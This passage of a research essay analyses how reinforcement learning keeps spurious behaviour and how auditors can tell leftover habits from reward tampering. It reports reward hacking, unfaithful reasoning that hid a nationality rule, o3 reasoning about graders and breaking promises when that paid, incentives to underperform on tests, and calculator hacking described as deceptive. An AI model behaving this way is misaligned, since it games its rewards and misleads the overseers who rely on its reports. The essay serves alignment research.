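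The benefit disappeared when Suau normalised the advantages. Most versions of PPO do this by subtracting the batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. When nearly all the advantages in a batch are tiny, normalisation scales them back up to the usual size. Suau suggests that this is why PPO did badly in the earlier study even though it uses advantages. GRPO normalises in a similar way, but these experiments did not include it.

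Suau designed the three tasks to expose policy confounding and draws no conclusion about more complex ones. The theorem assumes discrete states and actions, and it requires Q to come at least partly from observed returns. It fails in this form if Q, too, comes from a critic that ignores the key. Even where the theorem applies, Suau says, advantages do not guarantee that the agent will learn what causes the reward.

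### Vestigial reasoning

The text a language model writes before its answer may also contain irrelevant patterns left over from training. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a forum essay, proposes that training keeps many patterns of reasoning because they accompanied right answers, whether or not they helped produce them. The name compares these patterns to vestigial organs, which remain in an animal after losing their function.

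*Do models say what they learn?*, by Andy Arditi and colleagues, describes using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a loan officer that had to write its reasoning before each recommendation. The reward favoured approving all Canadian applicants and rejecting all American ones. The model learned this rule within about 150 steps and followed it for 99.5% of 2,000 new applicants. Yet its reasoning never gave nationality as a factor, and instead discussed matters such as income, age and employment.

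The essay attributes the persistence of irrelevant behaviour to how training assigns credit. Early on, the model approves some Canadians by chance after remarking on, say, their steady jobs, and the update strengthens both the remark and the approval. Later, the model can base its answer directly on nationality, and neither mentioning nationality nor dropping the remarks about jobs would increase its reward.

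If so, the trained model should still follow the rule without its reasoning. Arditi tested this for the essay by forcing the model to give a recommendation immediately. It followed the rule for 73.6% of applicants with the original prompt, and for 81.3% with a prompt that asked only for a recommendation. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so the model kept roughly half to two-thirds of its performance above chance. The essay attributes the loss to the unfamiliar format. That is plausible, but the loss could also mean that the model partly relied on its reasoning.

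An experiment in the original study supports the second reading. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, then changed the applicant's nationality in the prompt while keeping the same reasoning. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the model mostly followed its written reasoning rather than the prompt.

The reasoning could have this influence because it reflected nationality without naming it. The model treated a $1,090 gap between income and expenses as a minor concern for one Canadian applicant but as a serious risk for an otherwise identical American. The two experiments are compatible if the model learned to reach the answer both through the reasoning text and directly from the prompt. In that case, the text was partly redundant but still affected the answer.

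Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether a model's reasoning affects its answer in 40 reasoning tasks. They cut the reasoning short at each token, asked for the answer, and measured how much the answer's probability differed from its probability after the full reasoning. An average difference of zero means the reasoning had no effect on the answer. With Qwen2.5-3B, the average difference fell during training in 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 in 18.

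On tasks where the model's reasoning ended up having little influence on its answer and giving a reader little information, training the model to answer directly gave similar or better accuracy. The influence of reasoning rose reliably only on tasks where training improved accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Vestigial reasoning is therefore most likely on tasks that the model can learn to do without written reasoning.

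Even when a model needs its reasoning, the wording may be accidental. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that a reward for the final answer alone does not limit how far the wording can drift from ordinary language. They also trained three small models on school maths problems, with five runs for each method, and asked other models to guess the answers from parts of the reasoning. For the two models that had to learn new skills, the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after training on written solutions.

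Models trained in separate runs from the same starting model also had trouble following one another's reasoning, which suggests that each had changed in a different way. Sampling noise would produce this pattern. But Sullivan and Koller checked that the models still used their reasoning to reach their answers, so odd wording is not evidence that the reasoning is useless.

### Would a length penalty remove it?

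A commenter on *Vestigial reasoning in RL* objected that useless text should mostly disappear if developers penalise length, reward only outcomes, and test the model on inputs like those it was trained on. The loan experiment had no length penalty. The essay's author agreed that a penalty would probably work, and expected the loan model to eventually stop writing any reasoning.

The results for SWAP and Laser-D support the objection, since both removed a lot of text without reducing accuracy. But the correction is slow for a phrase that the model uses almost every time, and a short phrase incurs only a small length penalty. The penalty should therefore remove long digressions sooner than short habitual phrases.

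The author still advised against the length penalty because it might encourage the model to pack hidden meaning into fewer words, although longer text offers more room to hide a message. A more selective method targets text that comes after the model has settled on its answer. Before reinforcement learning starts, *Drop the Act* (2026) trains a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity, to recognise such text. Training with the probe's scores can then remove this text without changing the answer or directly rewarding short responses.

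### Illegible reasoning

For *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose tested 14 models and found that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often lapsed into random words and stray foreign characters, then wrote a coherent answer. When Jose cut off the reasoning where it became illegible and asked for an answer, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that this seemingly useless text was not merely left over.

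This is evidence that something after that point was useful, but it does not show that the nonsense itself helped, because the cut also removed any sensible reasoning that came later. If a model writes two steps of a calculation, a string of random words and then the third step, the cut removes the third step as well. A better test would delete only the random words and train the model on the edited text, so that the unfamiliar format did not lower its accuracy.

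Some of the illegible reasoning may not have come from training. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the R1 experiment on a different company's servers. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no response scored above 5. The share of correct answers rose from 36.6% to 40.5%. The company whose servers ran the original experiment had probably set the model up badly.

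Jose accepted that this had contaminated the results but thought, without much confidence, that the Qwen models might be less affected. The 53% figure may still be valid, since it came from QwQ, a Qwen model. Jose also sampled 100 responses to each of 100 questions and found almost no overall relationship between legibility and accuracy. Illegible reasoning therefore seems to have no general advantage over ordinary language, even if some of it is useful.

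### OpenAI's goblins

A behaviour can also spread from a setting where it earned a reward to one where it earns nothing. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explained why the company's language models had begun to mention goblins and similar creatures so often. After the release of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

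The company traced the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so goblins were mentioned nearly 80 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

OpenAI then compared training outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. This reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but as mentions rose in samples with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them.

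Two of the four reasons from the opening section fit this case. With the Nerdy instructions, creature words seem to have actually increased the reward, so the algorithm correctly strengthened them. Elsewhere the cause was generalisation, as when the useful test file made reading the score file more likely. Sampling noise may have determined which creature became popular first, but it would not explain why the reward was higher for these words in most datasets.

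The evidence for the first part is incomplete. Outputs that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward may have responded to that playfulness. The word would then have received credit for the style around it, and that credit would be spurious even within the Nerdy setting. OpenAI's description of the process is consistent with this explanation, since it begins with a reward for playful style and adds that some of the rewarded examples contained the verbal tic. Replacing "goblin" with a neutral word in the same outputs and scoring them again would show whether the reward responded to the word or to the style.

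The habit also spread through training on the model's outputs. Developers often collect responses from one model and train the next to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The next model learns whatever the responses contain, including phrases that no longer earn any reward. OpenAI found many examples of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit.

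OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. Although Nerdy was never available in GPT-5.5, the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to instruct its coding tool, Codex, not to mention them.

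## Telling leftover behaviour near the reward channel from tampering

Sampling noise, a faulty critic or training on other tasks can lead an agent to open its score file in most episodes, or to search its workspace for the program that will grade it, even if its reward never depended on these habits. They look like preparation for tampering because an agent would have to find the grader before it could interfere with it.

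Such habits may be more likely near the reward channel, the process that produces and delivers the reward. Graders usually run at the end of an episode, so actions that involve them tend to come shortly before the reward, when eligibility traces give the most credit. Opening or copying a log also leaves a record, which can attract accidental credit under hindsight methods. Observers are also more likely to notice these habits than one such as always opening a file of display settings, which would only seem inefficient.

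Reward tampering means influencing the reward channel instead of doing what the reward was meant to measure. Opening a file doesn't by itself influence the reward channel, so it isn't enough to distinguish a tamperer from an agent with a leftover habit. The difference could depend on the outcome, the incentive, the mechanism inside the policy, or the reason training kept the behaviour.

### Did the behaviour change the reward?

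Opening the score file is harmless under the outcome criterion if it leaves the expected return unchanged. A higher return could come from tampering or from a hint in the file that helps with the task, so the auditor also needs a measure of success that the agent cannot exploit.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes such a comparison. The researchers trained models on tasks with deliberate loopholes and labelled a response as hacking if it earned the reward only while the loophole existed. One small Qwen model learned to copy an answer hint in a maths problem and failed when the researchers removed or replaced the hint.

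The outcome criterion misses failed attempts at tampering. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents that read a planted solution file reliably won more often. Exploiting bugs in the environment's rules had mixed effects, partly because some models seemed unable to use them to win. An outcome test would not flag an agent that exploited a bug and still lost.

### Would changing the file pay?

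Tom Everitt and colleagues analyse incentives with causal influence diagrams, which show decisions, chance events and rewards as points, and causal influence as arrows between them. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes.

Suppose the grader sends the reward straight to the learning algorithm and writes a copy to the score file. Changing the file would not affect the reward. If the algorithm instead reads the reward from the file, the agent could increase its reward by changing the file. An agent that only opens the file behaves the same way in both cases.

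The incentive criterion therefore describes the environment more than the agent. If the file determines the reward, even an agent that has never opened it has an incentive to change it. Developers can use the criterion to decide which files to protect, but not to determine what a particular agent has learned. An agent may also have an incentive to change something near the grader only to get better information, for instance by turning on detailed logs to see which tests failed.

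The analysis depends on a correct diagram. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives pairs of diagrams that imply the same probabilities under every policy, but only the diagram with the full causal structure identifies the incentive correctly. Records of past episodes may therefore not be enough to determine which diagram is correct. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues for a broader definition of incentive, because the usual one excludes some influence on the reward as an accidental side effect.

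### Does the policy represent reward?

The mechanism criterion concerns whether the policy represents the grader or the reward and acts on that representation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking and measures it by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly describes a motivation as a pattern that favours actions the model believes will lead to a particular result. A model can have such a motivation without a coherent long-term goal. The term helps predict the model's choices and does not imply a separate component inside the network.

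A policy can exploit a grader without representing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. It may have learned this as a narrow habit, without reasoning about reward. Conversely, a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

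### Why did training keep the behaviour?

Philosophers of biology have a similar problem with the word "function". A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they thump.

In Ruth Millikan's historical account, developed in 1984, a trait's proper function is the effect by which earlier copies of the trait helped produce later ones. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. A new trait that happens to be useful has no function until selection has acted on it.

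Elliott Sober, also in 1984, distinguished selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. His example is a toy that lets only the smallest balls fall through its holes to the bottom. If all the smallest balls are green, there is selection of green balls but selection for small size, because colour makes no difference to which balls get through.

In reinforcement learning, the selected effect of a behaviour is the effect that explains why training kept the behaviour. Tampering is the selected effect of opening the score file only if training strengthened this habit because it led to changes in the reward channel that raised the reward. In the earlier example, useful test files strengthened a general tendency to open files, so there was selection for reading the tests but only selection of reading the score file, as a by-product of that tendency. If the habit came from sampling noise, there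 was no selection for any of its effects.

Both explanations can be partly true. Suppose an agent's rate of opening the file rises from 0.2 to 0.6 over a thousand single-episode updates with a step size of 0.1, which is a rise of 1.79 in the logit. If opening the file increased the reward through the reward channel by 0.01 on average, this would account for at most 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.25 of the rise. Something else, such as noise, would have produced most of the rise, even though opening the file did increase the reward slightly.

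The criteria disagree in several cases:

| Agent | Raised its reward? | Incentive to change the channel? | Represents reward? | Kept for its effect on the channel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a copy of its scores out of habit | No | No | No | No |
| Opens a file that determines its reward, but never changes it | No | Yes | No | No |
| Tries to raise its reward by changing a mere copy | No | No | Yes | Depends on earlier training |
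| Skips difficult tests by habit because this paid in training | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Changes its reward by accident for the first time | Yes | Yes | No | Not yet |

The last column distinguishes leftover behaviour from a learned exploit. It does not cover every danger a developer might worry about, because the agent that tries to change a copy has never raised its reward by doing so but would be dangerous if it had access to the original.

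### A leftover can find a real exploit

One objection to relying on selected effects is that a harmless habit can give an agent opportunities to tamper. Suppose that each time an agent opens the score file, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the file in a way that guarantees a reward of 1. An agent that opens the file in 60% of episodes will make such a change about once in 1,700 episodes, compared with about once in 100,000 for an agent that opens it in 1% of episodes.

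If both agents otherwise succeed half the time, changing the file has an advantage of about 0.5, so training will strengthen it. With a step size of 0.1 and fixed rates of opening the file, the chance of changing an open file would reach one half after roughly 34,000 episodes for the agent that opens it often, and after about two million for the agent that opens it less often. Opening the file now also raises the expected reward, so training begins to strengthen opening it because of its effect on the reward channel. An observer who sees only the file being opened could not detect this change.

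Real agents find exploits in similar ways. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) studies agents that come across weaknesses in parts of a grading system, such as a scoring script or a file of task data, while exploring normally to complete a task. An exploit may then spread to other problems, and *SimHack* (2026) ranks training problems by how strongly reinforcing a hack on one could increase hacking on others. The three highest-ranked problems were different, but the sample answers to all three took shortcuts instead of solving the problem.

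The objection shows that a verdict about selected effects applies only to the training completed so far. An auditor who calls a habit a leftover needs to check again after further training, especially if the agent has gained new access. Developers can also make the score file read-only without waiting for a verdict, which removes the opportunity to tamper with it, whatever the habit's history.

### Testing whether the behaviour pays

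An auditor can begin by comparing the rewards of existing outputs that contain the behaviour with those of matched outputs that do not. OpenAI used this kind of comparison to trace the source of its models' talk of goblins. Equal rewards suggest that the behaviour is a leftover, while higher rewards for outputs that contain it suggest that training may have favoured it.

The outputs being compared must come from the same tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and half the tasks are easy and half are hard. It opens its score file in 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones. It then succeeds in 74% of the episodes where it opens the file and 26% of those where it does not, even though opening the file has no effect. Comparing outputs within each task removes this error. But if the agent opens the file only when it has finished early, opening the file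 will still look useful.

Resampling from the same state avoids this problem. As in Zhang's definition of causal credit, the auditor restores the situation just before the agent would open the file and compares the average returns of many continuations with and without the action. Scoring each continuation with both the training grader and a clean grader also shows how the behaviour pays:

| Effect on training reward | Effect on clean grade | Likely interpretation |
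|---|---|---|
| None | None | The behaviour is irrelevant under the current policy |
| Higher | Higher | It helps with the task |
| Higher | None or lower | It exploits the training grader |

Detecting a small effect takes many samples. If the agent succeeds about half the time, measuring a difference of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.005 takes about 20,000 continuations of each kind. An average can also hide a rare exploit. If the agent guarantees its reward in the 1% of tasks where it can, the average benefit is only 0.005, and measuring it to the same relative precision takes about 80,000 continuations of each kind. A few dozen would be enough in the tasks that contain the exploit, and a causal influence diagram can help to find those tasks.

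Both comparisons measure what the behaviour earns when the test is run, which may differ from what it earned when the habit formed. For example, the score file may once have listed failed tests. To learn why training kept the behaviour, the auditor should repeat the comparison on saved copies of the agent from the period when the habit grew, using the rewards and files from that time.

### Cutting the link to reward

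A more direct test of the selected effect is to cut the behaviour's link to reward and keep training. The auditor makes two copies of the agent and trains one in the original environment. The other trains in an environment that is the same except that nothing the agent does to the score file can affect its reward. If the behaviour develops differently in the two copies, the link to reward influences it.

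Even a habit that began as an exploit can persist after the auditor cuts the link, if it doesn't reduce reward. A strong habit also changes slowly while it still increases reward. If opening the file raises the chance of success by 0.1 and the agent already opens it 99% of the time, a thousand more episodes with a step size of 0.1 would raise the rate only to about 99.1%.

The test works better if the auditor first reduces the habit to 50% in both copies. In the same example, the rate would then climb to about 87% after a thousand episodes in the original environment and stay near 50%, on average, in the altered one. The auditor would still need several runs in each environment, because even with a baseline, chance could move the logit by about 0.8 over a thousand episodes.

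The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) comes close to this test. In some software tasks, the agent could find the official solution in the project's history. The developers counted searches for these solutions while training Qwen3-32B on the unrepaired tasks. They also built repaired tasks for their own model and reported no reward hacking on them. Because the two models differed, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the repair. The searches were also counted by keyword, so the count includes attempts that earned no reward.

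### Comparing random seeds

Training several copies that differ only in their random seeds can show whether a habit came from sampling noise. If each copy is equally likely to drift either way, eight copies will all drift the same way about 1 time in 128. A habit that appears in some copies and weakens in others is more likely to be an accident.

Consistent results across copies do not prove that the behaviour earned reward, because shared parameters or clipping may push every copy in the same direction. Copies trained on random rewards can help reveal a bias in the algorithm.

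Inconsistent results can also mislead, because an agent may find a real exploit only by luck. If each run has a 10% chance of finding one, the habit will usually appear in at most one of eight copies. If one copy behaves differently, the auditor should run the resampling test on it before dismissing its behaviour as noise.

### Reversing the incentive

In the simplest version of this test, the developer penalises opening the score file and tells the agent about the penalty. An agent that opens the file to get reward should stop at once, while one that opens it by reflex will continue until further training removes the reflex. The test identifies what drives the behaviour now, but not whether it once exploited the grader, since a reflex that did would continue just as a harmless leftover would.

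Language models may also treat the setup as a trick. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a model sided with users over the grader because it reasoned that graders would reward that. To avoid this, the researchers change a model's beliefs by training it on invented articles and textbooks instead of putting the information in the prompt.

They train two copies of the model on opposite claims. One set of documents might describe a grader that prefers one way of writing a loop in a program, while users prefer another. The other set reverses these preferences. If *f* is the first way of writing the loop, then

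grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f* − rate of *f* when the users prefer *f*

A model that always writes loops the same way has a gap of zero, and one that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points. Using two copies matters because a single set of documents could make one style more common just by mentioning it. As a check, the researchers tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit graders. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

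### Metagaming in OpenAI's o3

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, examines how OpenAI's reasoning model o3 changed during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. It defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. For instance, a model fixing a program may reason about what hidden tests will check.

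Metagaming increased in both capability and alignment tests, as did searches for a grader that the model assumed existed. In alignment tests, the share of responses that mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning cannot fully explain the increase, because in one test metagaming became more common while reasoning length stayed about the same. Successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training environments.

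Spurious credit could explain some of this if remarks about graders happened to appear in successful responses. The model also increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for its supposed oversight, and one would expect drift to produce arbitrary wording like this.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya think that metagaming is useful to the model and that training may favour it for this reason. This is consistent with successful hacking being rare, because reasoning about a grader can raise the reward without any hacking. For example, a model that considers hidden tests may correctly handle an unusual input it would otherwise have missed. Metagaming also increased in more recent training runs, so sampling noise alone is an unlikely explanation. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya do not report whether training responses with metagaming received more reward than matched responses without it,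 so they have not shown that metagaming raised the reward.

They also reversed the incentive in a question-answering test. In one version, they told the model that scoring above a threshold would prevent its deployment, and in the other, that scoring below it would. Awareness of the evaluation rose significantly during training only in the first version, which gave the model a reason to underperform.

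This result counts against a fixed verbal habit, which should have grown in both versions. It is weaker evidence against spurious credit, since training can accidentally strengthen a habit that appears only in certain situations. The model also has more to reason about when answering well conflicts with being deployed. The experiment reversed the consequences for deployment but not the reward in training, so it cannot show whether metagaming had earned reward before.

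The later experiments by Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs about the grader itself. In one test, o3 had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. The researchers trained copies to believe either that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, or the reverse:

| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
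|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the model also increasingly followed the grader's programming style preferences, while its preferences between other authorities changed little. These results are good evidence for the mechanism criterion. By late in training, beliefs about the grader had a large effect on what the model did. We would not expect this if remarks about graders were only leftover text.

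They do not settle why training produced this sensitivity, and they do not show that every remark about a grader matters, because metagaming and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model can reason about oversight and then ignore it, or act on its beliefs about the grader without mentioning them. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

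The effect of later safety training varied between tests. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the model was now acting well for better reasons or had stopped writing its metagaming down. In the second case, an auditor who looks only for explicit remarks about graders could wrongly conclude that a harmless habit had disappeared.

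o3's reasoning about graders was most plausibly at least partly functional, with some accidental wording around it. To test whether the reward selected for this reasoning, researchers could resample training responses from just before a remark about grading, with and without the remark, and compare the rewards under the original grader.

### Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched the web. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls it a form of reward hacking and reports that it was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in a comparison of GPT-5 models. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists it among deceptive behaviours as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

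OpenAI's article on simulated deployment does not describe the reward behind the habit. A simple explanation would be that a flaw in training gave extra reward for using the browser, whether or not the search was useful. If so, using the browser did raise the reward, and the algorithm credited it correctly. In Sober's terms, there was selection for using the browser, but perhaps only selection of doing arithmetic there, if arithmetic was just an easy way to use it.

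The habit would then be a learned exploit but not reward tampering, because the model would have satisfied a badly chosen condition for reward without interfering with the process that measured it. It also would not have needed to represent the grader, because a simple tendency to use the browser would have earned the same reward.

An auditor with access to the original reward could test this explanation by scoring matched responses with and without the browser call. If the explanation is right, the call should raise the reward even when the answer is the same.

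The habit persisted in later models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports it in 11.0 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 from GPT-5.4. These rates alone cannot show whether training still rewarded the habit. Like the mentions of goblins, it could have passed from one model to the next through training on earlier models' outputs.

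The same study shows how resampling can mislead. The researchers took real conversations with GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 write new final responses, and predicted a calculator hacking rate of 1.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 21 times higher. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. An auditor who relied on that simulation would have concluded that the habit had almost disappeared, even though it had become about three times as common.
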